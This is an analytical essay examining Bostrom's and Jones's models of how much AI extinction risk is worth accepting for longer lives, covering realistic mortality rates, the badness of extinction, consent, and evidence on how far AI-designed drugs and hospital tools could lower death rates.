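All these delays depend on an annual mortality rate of one in 40. Holding that rate constant is the simplest way to give people 40 remaining years on average, and it works in the go/no-go model, where only the averages matter. But the waiting rule uses m₀ as the share of people who will die in the coming year, and one in 40 is far too high for that. It would mean about 205 million deaths a year in a world of 8.2 billion people. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the population.

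The two rates differ because real mortality is concentrated at older ages. Relatively few of the people alive today will die this year, but more will die each year as they get older, so their remaining lives can still average 40 years.

Using 0.76% instead of one in 40 lowers the threshold for the first year of waiting at 20% risk from 1.9 points to about 0.5. The rule is still correct. It compares a launch now with a launch slightly later, so only deaths between the two dates count. Each of those deaths also means the same number of years lost, because in the model successful AI would give an 80-year-old and a child 1,400 years each.

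Individual thresholds differ even more. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country loses almost nothing by waiting, since their yearly chance of dying is already as low as it would be after a successful launch. Someone with a 10% chance of dying within the year should want to wait only if waiting would cut the extinction risk by about eight percentage points. Bostrom recognises that the old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, but his timing formulas give everyone the same death rate.

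Waiting does more harm as time passes, because the model counts only people alive today and they are getting older. As a rough illustration, suppose their yearly death rate starts at 0.76% and grows by 3.7% each year, so that they have 40 years left on average. The rate would be about 1.1% after ten years and would take more than 30 years to reach 2.5%. If the future is not discounted, the starting risk is 20% and each year removes 10% of the remaining risk, the best delay is about eight years, compared with 8.1 months in Bostrom's table. The risk at launch is then about 8% instead of 19%. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is about 15 years instead of 9.4.

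Discounting makes the difference even larger. The next table shows by how many percentage points an initial risk of 20% must fall in the first year to make waiting worthwhile.

| | One in 40 dies each year | 0.76% die in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 3% discounting | 1.3 | 0 |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good after AI | 2.9 | 1.5 |

In the middle row, at the actual death rate, a short wait would be worthwhile even if AI became no safer. Few people would die during the wait, and the year of ordinary life that the rest kept would be worth about as much as what they gave up by delaying the launch. The 1.5 points in the bottom row come from the assumption that life will be better as well as longer, so with 3% discounting, longer lives alone give no reason to hurry at first.

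### A slowdown of one or two years

These thresholds can help assess a proposal to slow AI development by a year or two. The table gives the highest risk that a launch after a two-year delay could carry and still leave people alive today with at least as many expected years of life as an immediate launch. It uses the undiscounted model, and its last column uses the rising death rate from the illustration above.

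| Risk today | Risk after two years, at one in 40 | Risk after two years, at the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 16.0% | 18.9% |
| 50% | 47.6% | 49.3% |

If the risk today were only 1%, a two-year delay would lose more expected years of life than it saved at either death rate, even if it removed the risk altogether. If the risk were 5%, the delay would have to remove almost all of it with one in 40 people dying each year, but only a little over a quarter of it at the actual death rate.

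The effect of two years of safety work is uncertain. In Bostrom's scenarios, safety work before AGI exists removes either 5% or 10% of the remaining risk each year. At 5%, a risk of 20% would fall to about 18% after two years. That would justify the delay at the actual death rate, but not if one person in 40 died each year. At 10%, the risk would fall to 16.2%, which would easily justify the delay at the actual death rate and narrowly fail to justify it at the higher rate.

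A year of delay would lower the risk more if it came after AGI existed. In the scenario where AGI is available today, a one-year pause lowers the risk from 20% to about 11%, enough to justify the pause at either death rate. This is why Bostrom prefers a late pause to a general slowdown.

A late pause may be hard to arrange. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the current lead, whoever holds it, is only a few months. A pause of a year or two would therefore need government action or an agreement between rivals, and he lists ways either could backfire. Development might move to less careful companies or countries. If computer chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance abruptly once it ended, leaving less time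 to adapt. In either case, the pause would reduce risk by less than the safety work alone would suggest, and could even increase it.

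## Whether extinction is worse than the sum of individual deaths

Jones and Bostrom weigh medical gains against extinction risk on a single scale. This works only if a 10% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of people. If extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths, their cutoffs for acceptable risk are too high.

### What the equivalence implies

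Jones recognises that people who reject this equivalence might want "more conservative cutoffs", but he does not estimate how much lower they would be. Bostrom uses the same equivalence in his definition of risk. He says in a footnote that the probability of doom could be taken more generally as the expected fraction of the population that dies at launch.

Bostrom's go/no-go model accepts an extinction risk of up to about 97%, at which people can expect 42 more years of life on average. The average is the same for a launch that is certain to kill a random 97% of people and let the rest live 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would agree to that second launch, yet it would leave about 250 million survivors who could rebuild, whereas the first would probably leave nobody.

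Bostrom replied that killing part of the population might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the numbers are the same. He also noted that some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances, and the lottery would give a few people enormously long lives and kill the rest. Both replies explain why the lottery seems worse than the gamble, but neither is a reason to ignore the survivors.

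In Jones's model, extinction is no worse than the sum of individual deaths, even though the planner counts future generations. This is because Jones assumes that births are a fixed percentage of the population. If 10% of people died, the population would be 10% smaller at every later date. A 10% chance of extinction would also lower the expected population by 10% at every later date.

Real populations can recover. Suppose the world replaced its losses within 50 years, and humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years at a constant size. If 10% of people died, the world would lose at most 10% of 50 years, or five years of its whole population's life. A 10% chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 10% of 10,000 years, or 1,000 years, which is at least 200 times as bad.

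Discounting greatly reduces this difference. At 2% a year, the first 50 years account for 63% of the future's total weight, so the same extinction risk might count as only 1.6 times as bad as the individual deaths. Treating the two as equivalent is therefore a reasonable approximation only for a planner who discounts heavily.

### Parfit's comparison and the loss of future generations

The best-known argument that extinction is worse than the sum of individual deaths comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

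With today's population, the war that kills 99% of people would cause about 8.1 billion deaths, and killing everyone would add 82 million. If only the deaths counted, the additional harm would be about 1% of the total. Parfit argued that killing everyone would also end the possibility that survivors eventually restore civilization, which might then last far longer than it has so far.

Parfit seems to have been right about most people. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, surveyed 2,507 people in samples of the British public, the American public and British students. Participants thought that humanity should prevent its own extinction, but they did not generally judge extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction that allowed recovery. More of them judged it uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species. Perhaps people think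 of an animal species as a whole but of humanity as individuals who would die.

This gives the equivalence only limited support from public opinion. Judging near-extinction to be almost as bad as extinction is different from judging a 10% chance of extinction to be no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. People also overlook future generations, but that does not show that those generations do not matter.

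*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost for each second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies. It assumes that the supercluster contains 10¹³ stars and that about ten billion people could live around each. On those figures, the loss is more than ten trillion potential lives a second. If future people could exist as computer simulations, the estimate rises to about 10²⁹.

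Bostrom concluded that these numbers favor reducing existential risk over developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste a tiny part of what humanity could achieve, while extinction would waste all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, one percent of it is ten million years. He therefore concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

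On this view, the people who die of ordinary causes during a delay still count, but they are very few compared with everyone who might live later. A planner who accepted this view would not launch AI early to save them if waiting made humanity's survival even slightly more likely.

### The person-affecting reply

Someone who takes a person-affecting view can answer that extinction doesn't harm people who are never born, because there is nobody who misses out. It harms the people it kills, and the harm to each of them is the same whether or not everyone else dies too.

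Bostrom also pointed out in 2003 that almost any important decision changes who will be born, because it changes which sperm fertilizes which egg. If AI were launched in 2040 instead of 2030, different children would soon be born. Whichever date was chosen, none of the children born afterward as a result could complain that the other date would have been better for them, because they would not have existed if it had been chosen.

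In the same paper, Bostrom estimated that, on this view, extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive. He considered that a very large disaster, but one of the same order as poverty, hunger and disease. If some of those people might live to benefit from very advanced technology, how soon it arrived would matter too, because they could die before then. A person-affecting planner would need to balance deaths from old age against the risk of a catastrophe. Bostrom works out that balance in detail in his 2026 paper.

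The reply succeeds only if future people count for nothing, including the grandchildren whom people alive today hope to have. Growiec and Prettner show why in *The Paradox of Doom*. A purely selfish person has no reason to distinguish between dying alone and dying with everyone else, but someone who cares about their descendants does, because births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. In a population of constant size, the planner's discount rate includes only the risk of extinction, not ordinary deaths.

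Asked why he had built a paper on this view, Bostrom said it might be one component of a more complex morality, or one caucus in a "moral parliament" where different theories each have some votes. He saw value in working out what each theory implies before combining them. The cutoff depends heavily on how the votes are divided. In the earlier example with 10,000 future years for every person alive today, it is one third if those years count for nothing, 12.5% if they count for 1% of their full value, and 0.2% if they count fully.

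### Why caring more about the future can raise the cutoff

Jones found that giving more weight to future people can make extinction risk more acceptable if AI also lengthens lives, whereas in the results so far it has made the risk less acceptable. He lowered ρ − b (impatience minus the birth rate) from 1% to −0.45% and recalculated his cutoffs for the case where AI immediately brings infinite consumption.

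| Curvature (γ) | Usual discounting, same mortality | Usual discounting, half the mortality | Less discounting, same mortality | Less discounting, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 95.1% | 91.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 30.4% | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 26.9% | 0.9% | 91.0% |

If mortality stays the same, less discounting cuts the acceptable risk by more than half when γ is 2 or 3, because extinction would now destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk triples, to about 91%. Jones says the results are very similar when growth is 10% instead of infinite.

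The effective discount rate in the last column is 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it. Holding the benefit of a year at its ceiling in both worlds removes the effect of higher consumption and leaves only that of health. The future is then worth 182 years at that benefit (1/0.0055) without AI and 2,000 years (1/0.0005) with it. Welfare is therefore 11 times as high with AI, so the cutoff is 1 − 1/11, or 91%.

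This happens because every later generation gets the longer lives too. Less discounting increases the loss from extinction, but in this example it increases the loss from never having AI by more.

How much larger depends on the discount rate Jones chose. With ρ − b at zero, the same calculation gives a cutoff of 50%. The cutoff rises to 83% at −0.4% and 98% at −0.49%. At −0.5%, welfare with AI becomes infinite, and any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Jones's −0.45% is close to that point, so the 91% cutoff is weak evidence of what a planner who cares about the future would generally accept.

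The result also depends on how the population changes. If the planner has no impatience, the birth rate must be 0.45% a year. With mortality at 1%, the population without AI then shrinks by 0.55% a year, halving every 126 years, and humanity slowly dies out. AI almost stops this decline. If births are instead 1% a year and impatience is 0.55%, the population stays constant without AI and grows by 0.5% a year forever with it.

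In both cases, AI's main contribution is a larger future population. If people had fewer children as they lived longer, and the population followed the same path with AI as without it, the cutoff at γ = 2 would fall from 91.2% to 3.1%, the same cutoff as with no health improvement. When a planner adds up years of life, one person who lives 200 years counts the same as two people who live 100 years each, one after the other. Someone who thinks the long life is better needs a further reason, for example that the first of those two people would not want to die.

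Jones's example with a fixed number of births each year, which gave a cutoff of 50%, does not answer this objection, because AI also doubles the number of people alive at any time in that example.

### Launching AI later instead of never

*Astronomical Waste* and Jones's low-discounting result both give great weight to the future, but the first suggests extreme caution and the second suggests a gamble at odds of ten to one against survival. Much of the conflict arises because they consider different alternatives to launching now. Bostrom compared reaching an advanced future sooner with reaching it later, while Jones compares AI now with no AI ever. Jones recognises that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, and says that calculations like his apply at that point.

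In that paper he does not calculate the effect of a delay, but his discount rates allow a rough estimate. Suppose the same AI could be launched ten years from now with no risk of extinction, and the benefit of a year is again at its ceiling. With less discounting, a successful launch today is worth 2,000. If the launch comes ten years later, the wait is worth 9.7 and everything afterwards is worth 1,893, or about 1,903 in total. The cutoff for launching today is then 1 − 1,903/2,000, or 4.9%, instead of 91%.

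The next table extends this arithmetic to other delays and adds a case with no discounting. In that case, the same number of people are born each year, AI doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and humanity lasts another million years if it survives the launch. None of these figures come from Jones or Bostrom.

| | Safe AI after 1 year | Safe AI after 10 years | Safe AI after 100 years | No AI ever |
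|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's usual discounting | 0.5% | 4.5% | 22% | 25% |
| Jones's lower discounting | 0.5% | 4.9% | 38% | 91% |
| No discounting, fixed births | 0.00005% | 0.0005% | 0.005% | 50% |

In Jones's model, the discount rate matters a lot if the alternative to having AI now is never having it, but hardly at all if the alternative is waiting ten years. In the top two rows, each of the first few years of delay adds about half a percentage point to the acceptable risk. AI lowers mortality by the same amount. Ten more years of higher mortality leave the population about 5% smaller, and it stays that much smaller forever because births are a fixed percentage of the population.

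In the bottom row, the population recovers. A ten-year delay is about as bad as losing five of the million years, so the planner would accept an extinction risk of only one in 200,000 to avoid it. This is close to the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste*. The large cutoffs for never having AI therefore do not apply to a decision about speed.

The table assumes that a delay would remove all the extinction risk from AI and that there is no extinction risk from other causes. Both assumptions lower the cutoffs. A real delay would probably not remove all of AI's risk. With Jones's lower discounting, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut that risk from 20% to below about 16%. If other causes carried an extinction risk of 0.1% a year and AI would end it, a ten-year delay would itself carry a risk of about 1%, and the planner in the bottom row would accept roughly that much risk from AI to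 avoid the delay.

Binder (2021) modeled the timing of AGI deployment in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk, since they may die during a long delay that humanity as a whole could survive.

### What people want and whether they would agree

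So far, planners have decided how much future generations matter. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this leaves out what people themselves want. In his 2026 essay *Full speed ahead!*, he criticises Bostrom for considering mainly people's own well-being, when many also care what happens to humanity after they die.

Bostrom does discuss concern for other people. A grandmother might want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have longer to live without AI than she does. But her grandchildren might want an earlier one for her sake, so he expects such wishes roughly to cancel out. Häggström points out that this argument covers only concern for people alive now. If the grandmother and her grandchildren all want humanity to continue, those wishes add up instead of cancelling out.

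The effect on the cutoff depends on how strong that wish is. Suppose someone with 40 years left values humanity's survival as much as another 40 years of their own life. If AI would raise their remaining years to 60, their cutoff falls from 33% to 20%, because they are risking the equivalent of 80 years to get 100. If AI would give them 1,400 years, it falls only from 97% to 94%. For it to fall to 10%, they would have to value humanity's survival as much as 12,200 years of their own life.

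The wish for humanity to survive has a larger effect on people who care less about living for centuries. Someone who would accept at most a 10% risk of death to double their remaining years has a cutoff of 42% for the 1,400-year life, but about 26% if they also value humanity's survival as much as their own remaining life.

Häggström expects real people to be far more cautious. He thinks that an average person, asked what chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, and would more likely find the question crazy. He cites no survey to support this guess, and Bostrom cites none on acceptable extinction risk either. Schubert and colleagues compared how bad different catastrophes seemed to people, so their results don't show what risk people would take for a cure or a longer life.

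Bostrom cites a 1998 study in which Tsevat and colleagues asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two thirds would give up a month at most. Bostrom takes this as evidence that people still value life at an advanced age, but it could equally mean that they would be reluctant to gamble the time they have left.

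A refusal to accept even a 1% risk would also be hard to interpret. The person might care very strongly about humanity, have little interest in living for centuries, or not believe that AI could deliver such a life. Bostrom notes that people's stated preferences about timing can differ from their interests for a reason like the last one, since they disagree about how risky AI is and how good life would be afterwards. Häggström anticipates this argument and objects that overriding people's wishes because they are confused is paternalism, which he would not support if it meant a 95% chance that everyone dies.

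People also disagree about how much concern for the distant future our behavior shows. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one participant argued that falling birth rates and the way people save show little. Another pointed to rules that require nuclear waste to be contained for hundreds of years. Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on such things than on their current citizens, and often leave debts to the next generation. His opponent accepted that people care less about future generations, but said this was drastically different from being indifferent to human extinction. Since even a 1% weight on future people can lower a cutoff for acceptable risk from 33% to 12.5%, whether people give the future any weight matters more than whether they give it equal weight.

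Häggström's other objection, in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), is about consent. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing the passenger and the passenger's two closest family members. Any sensible passenger would refuse. The jump is also a bad trade under Bostrom's models, since a 1% risk of death takes about 146 days off the life expectancy of someone with 40 years left. But the driver at least asks the passenger, whereas AI developers don't ask the people they put at risk.

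In his 2026 essay, Häggström says that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban on superintelligence, which even he considers excessive. He asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A participant in the online discussion similarly criticized Bostrom's surgery analogy, in which a planner makes the decision that would normally belong to the patient.

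Decker replies in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people impose risks on each other all the time, for example by driving to work or passing on the flu. But those risks are tiny, and nearly everyone creates them and benefits from the activities behind them. Voters can also change traffic laws. A 1% risk of extinction from AI, which a few companies are building, amounts to 82 million expected deaths.

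A better reply is that people who die waiting for treatments AI could have provided did not consent to the delay either. But medicine has different consent rules for acting and for holding back. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the patient will die without the operation. Anyone who extends that rule to AI will think that launching it requires consent in a way that delaying it does not.

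Bostrom could also say that he is asking which launch date would be best for people, and that who has the right to choose it is a separate question. He states that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. On that reading, consent is an additional condition, so a launch whose risk is below the global planner's cutoff could still be wrong because most people had not agreed to it.

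In a worldwide vote of the kind Häggström wants, most votes would come from people outside the countries developing AI. The global planner also counts those people equally, but by their years of life, whether or not they want to take the risk. If the countries with the heaviest disease burden voted for caution, a planner who favoured speed for their sake would overrule them.

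## How far AI could lower mortality

Jones and Bostrom assume a medical benefit from AI and use it to calculate the acceptable extinction risk. In 2025 lecture slides, Jones links his assumption of halved mortality to cures for cancer and heart disease, which he suggests would come with economic growth of 10% a year. But curing those two diseases would lengthen life much less than his model implies, because real death rates rise steeply with age.

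### Why curing a major disease adds only a few years

Death rates at most adult ages rise by about 10% with each year of age, according to *The human longevity record may hold for decades* (2018), so they double roughly every seven years. If a treatment halved the death rate at every age, adults would have about the same death rates as people seven years younger have now. An 80-year-old, for example, would have the death rate of a 73-year-old. Life expectancy would therefore rise by about seven years.

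The illustrative life table below follows 1,000 people from the age of 40. Their death rate starts at 0.11% a year and rises at 10% a year, so they have 40 years left on average. The middle column shows the results without a disease that causes a quarter of deaths at every age, slightly more than the share caused by either heart disease or cancer in the United States.

| Still alive at age | Present death rates | A quarter of deaths removed | Half of deaths removed |
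|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 933 | 949 | 966 |
| 70 | 813 | 856 | 902 |
| 80 | 559 | 647 | 748 |
| 90 | 202 | 301 | 449 |
| 100 | 13 | 38 | 113 |
| Average years left at 40 | 40.0 | 42.8 | 46.7 |

The cure in the middle column prevents many deaths, and 88 more people reach 80. But it adds less than three years to the average life, because most of the people it saves are old and soon die of something else. A person saved at 80 lives about ten more years. Heart disease and cancer together cause about two fifths of American deaths, and curing both would add about five years to the average life.

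Halving mortality doubles life expectancy in Jones's model, which has a constant death rate, but lengthens remaining life by only a sixth in the life table. Cutting the constant rate by about a seventh would have the same effect as in the life table. With that smaller cut, Jones's extinction-risk cutoff for 10% growth with γ at 2 would be about 12% instead of 29%, and growth alone accounts for almost 5 of those 12 points.

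Even Bostrom's more modest case, in which people have 60 years left instead of 40, would require death rates at every age to fall by 87%. Doubling the remaining years to 80 would require a 98% fall.

Slowing the rise in death rates with age would be far more effective. If death rates rose by 5% with each year of age from 40, instead of 10%, a 40-year-old could expect to live another 67 years. If they stopped rising altogether, the same person could expect more than 900. To reach Bostrom's 1,400 years, medicine would also have to make old people young again, since an 80-year-old's death rate of about 6% would need to fall by 99%. The very high cutoffs therefore require AI to produce treatments for ageing, not just cures for individual diseases.

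### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

Zasocitinib, one of the most advanced AI-designed drugs, would have little effect on mortality. It is a daily pill for psoriasis, which can make life miserable but seldom kills. Takeda has tested it on 693 and 1,108 patients in two completed phase 3 trials, the large final-stage studies that regulators normally require before approval. After 16 weeks, about 70% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% and 13% on placebo. In a head-to-head trial, it cleared the skin completely in over 35% of patients, more than 2.5 times the rate for the rival pill Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. The US Food and Drug Administration is due to decide on approval in early 2027.

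Rentosertib treats a much deadlier disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Half of patients die within three to four years. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to naming a drug candidate. This usually takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*.

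*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers, followed by a 12-week trial in which 71 patients received either a placebo or one of three dosing schedules, with about 18 people in each group. The main sign of benefit was in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. AJMC's *AI derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* reports that it rose by an average of 98 ml on the highest dose and fell by 20 ml on placebo. The 95% confidence intervals were wide and overlapped, running from 11 to 186 ml for the highest dose and from −116 to 76 ml for the placebo. Quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive.

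In a phase 3 trial that began in September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and treat them for a year. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if conditions are favourable.

The primary outcome of that trial is again lung capacity, a surrogate for survival. Researchers can measure a surrogate sooner than survival itself, but a drug can improve it without making anyone live longer. Insilico Medicine also reports that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's age from chemical markers. A younger reading is even weaker evidence, because it does not show that the patient will die later.

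AI has so far helped more with the early stages of drug development than with the later ones. According to *Redefining drug discovery*, 21 of the 24 AI-generated molecules that had finished phase 1 by the end of 2023 succeeded, compared with a historical success rate of 40–65%. In phase 2, about 40% of AI molecules succeeded, which is similar to the rate for other drugs. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the difference to what each phase tests. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, and AI can help design molecules with these properties. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen protein helps patients, which depends on how well researchers understand the disease.

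Even the advantage in phase 1 is disputed. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* attributes to Bender and colleagues the argument that most AI programmes work on diseases and chemistry that researchers already know well, where safety problems are less likely anyway. Some AI programmes have also been disappointing. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's drug REC-994 showed limited efficacy, and that Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested the approach would not work well.

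About 7.9% of drugs that enter phase 1 win approval, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. If AI raised success in phase 1 to 21 in 24 but didn't change success rates in later stages, that share would rise to between 11% and 17%. More drugs would reach patients for the same number of trials, but most candidates would still fail.

### Hospital trials that counted deaths

AI tools in hospitals can affect survival much sooner than new drugs can, because they help doctors use existing treatments. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin and colleagues (2024) report a randomised trial of 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan. Software read each patient's heart tracing and, in one group, alerted the doctor when the predicted risk of death was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in that group had died, compared with 4.3% in the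 other.

This is a direct effect on mortality, equal to about one death prevented for every 140 patients. The estimated reduction in the death rate was 17%, with a confidence interval of 1% to 30%. The patients were already in hospital, and three months is a short time. Even if such tools cut death rates by 17% at every age in the whole population, life expectancy in the life table above would rise by a little under two years.

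A much smaller trial, by Shimabukuro and colleagues (2017), tested software that warns of severe sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Six of the 67 intensive-care patients in the group with the software died, compared with 16 of the 75 in the group without it. The difference is large, but with so few deaths it could easily be much smaller in a larger trial.

Screening trials tend to measure detection. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which enrolled about 106,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists using AI detected 29% more breast cancers than radiologists without it. Finding a cancer early can save a life, but some of the extra cancers would never have killed the patient, so the number of lives saved could be much smaller than the number of extra cancers found.

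### The case for much larger gains

People who predict dramatic gains are thinking of much more capable systems than these. The best-known prediction is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He predicted that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He expected it to prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, eliminate most cancers and perhaps double the human lifespan to 150 years. In January 2025 he again said that AI might double lifespans within five to ten years. A few months later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on the American television programme *60 Minutes* that AI might help to end all disease within about a decade.

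Amodei argues that AI can read the literature, form hypotheses and design molecules very quickly, with thousands of copies working at once, but cannot make cells divide faster or mice age sooner. Still, he thinks much of the progress in biology comes from a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, that make many other experiments possible. More intelligence might produce such discoveries ten times as often, and better experiments would mean fewer wasted years in the laboratory.

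He reasons similarly about clinical trials, which he thinks take so long partly because many drugs barely work. If a drug's effect is twice as large, a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect it. The first Covid vaccines, which had very large effects, went from design to emergency use in under a year. If AI produced drugs that worked as well as those vaccines, trials would be a smaller obstacle than they are for rentosertib.

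Bostrom goes further and argues that a superintelligence could develop therapies that restore old people to full youthful health. Häggström, one of his sharpest critics, agrees that the prospects for radical life extension "do look excellent" if a superintelligence is successfully aligned, but objects to the risks Bostrom would take to get there.

A superintelligence capable of this might arrive decades after AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates the gap between AGI and an AI that could produce a century of technological progress in a year if it had its own laboratories and factories. The essay gives a 25% chance that the gap is less than two years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten. It also gives a 25% chance that the gap is 50 years or more, perhaps because progress needs many people tinkering with each generation of technology before the next becomes possible. In the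 life table, only one in five of today's 40-year-olds would be alive after 50 years.

### Trials, regulators and the limits demographers see

Discovery is a small part of the time it takes to develop a drug. Development typically takes 10 to 15 years, and the clinical stage alone takes a median of 8.3 years, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. Shortening discovery to 18 months from three to five years, as rentosertib's developers did, saves at most three and a half years. Even if discovery took no time, patients would still wait more than eight years for a typical drug. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* concludes that AI may help mainly by speeding up work before trials begin, since AI-designed drugs have progressed through trials at about the same rate as others.

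Bostrom doubts that AI systems short of full AGI would lower death rates quickly. He points out that new treatments must go through long trials and then need more time to reach patients worldwide. But in his models, the benefits of superintelligence arrive at launch. A superintelligence might need fewer trials if it could predict a drug's effects accurately, but regulators would first have to learn to trust its predictions.

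Treatments for ageing are especially hard to test. Suppose a drug halved the speed at which death rates rise with age, and researchers gave it to 1,000 people aged 70 for three years. On the life table's figures, about 68 of them would die, compared with 73 in a group of the same size without the drug. Chance could easily produce a difference of five deaths, so a trial would need about 37,000 people in each group to detect the effect reliably. The drug would be very valuable, but most of its benefit would come decades later. Companies therefore want to use ageing clocks as surrogates for survival, so it matters whether the clocks predict it.

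Demographers also have reasons to doubt that AI could double life expectancy. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 years to 75, and Amodei argues that doubling it again would continue the trend. But much of that rise came from saving children, and saving a newborn adds more than 70 years of life, compared with about ten for an 80-year-old. *The phenotypic expansion and its boundaries* (2014) also observes that preventing deaths among the young raises life expectancy more easily than extending old age. Few children now die in rich countries, so medicine cannot repeat the increase there in the same way.

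Life expectancy has been rising more slowly. *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (Olshansky and colleagues, 2024) found that improvements in the longest-lived populations had slowed since 1990. It concluded that at most about 15% of women and 5% of men would reach 100 unless medicine could slow ageing. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) studied people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. Among people born earlier in the century, life expectancy had risen by about five and a half months with each birth year. The forecasts reduce that gain by 37–52%, mostly because childhood deaths were already so low that they had little room to fall further.

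Progress is hard to see at the oldest ages. After 110, a person has about an even chance of surviving each year. Few people therefore live to their late 110s, which is why *The human longevity record may hold for decades* projected that Jeanne Calment's record of 122 years would stand until about 2045, even with the number of people reaching 110 growing by 7% a year.

These trends are good evidence that faster progress of the usual kind would not double lifespans. Suppose life expectancy would rise by two to three months a year without advanced AI. Fifty to 100 years of such progress would add between 8 and 25 years, however quickly AI delivered it, while Amodei's doubling to 150 requires another 75. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) builds this kind of limit into a model of scientific progress. It estimates survival at each age from American records and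 forecasts, and life expectancy in the model rises more and more slowly. Pausing science for a year in the model therefore sets people back by at most one year of the health trend.

The trends are much weaker evidence about treatments that slow or reverse ageing, since no such treatment was in use when the demographers collected their data. *The phenotypic expansion and its boundaries* notes that extreme predictions of life extension have largely been too high, but that predictions from standard life tables, which assume death rates will not change, have consistently been too low. Past life expectancy therefore cannot settle whether AI can treat ageing, which is a question about biology and about AI.

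### What smaller, later or uncertain gains do to the cutoff

The next table gives the risk cutoff for the 40-year-old with 40 years left, counting all years equally. The risk comes at launch, even where the benefit starts later. In the last column, the benefit starts after 20 years and has a one-in-four chance of arriving if there is no catastrophe.

| Effect of AI on death rates | Years left if it starts at once | Cutoff if it starts at once | Cutoff if it starts in 20 years | Cutoff with a one-in-four chance in 20 years |
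|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter lower at every age | 42.8 | 6.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Half as high at every age | 46.7 | 14% | 12% | 3.4% |
| Rise with age half as fast | 66.9 | 40% | 21% | 6.1% |
| Those of a healthy 20-year-old | 1,400 | 97% | 97% | 89% |

In this table, curing a disease as deadly as cancer justifies an extinction risk of only about 6%, even if the cure is certain and immediate. Halving mortality raises the cutoff to 14%, compared with 50% if the death rate were constant.

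The delay lowers the cutoff only a little in the first two rows, because 93% of 40-year-olds live to 60 and most of the deaths the treatment could prevent come later. The delay matters more for a treatment that slows ageing, which does the most good when it starts early. Older people lose far more from the delay, because only a quarter of today's 70-year-olds would still be alive in 20 years. A planner who counted everyone alive today would have to include older people.

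In the bottom row, delay and uncertainty make little difference to the cutoff. Even a 1% chance of the 1,400-year life, starting in 20 years, would give a cutoff of 24%, higher than for a certain and immediate halving of mortality. On this measure, if a planner gives rejuvenation even a small chance, that chance determines the cutoff, and better evidence about ordinary medicine will hardly change it.

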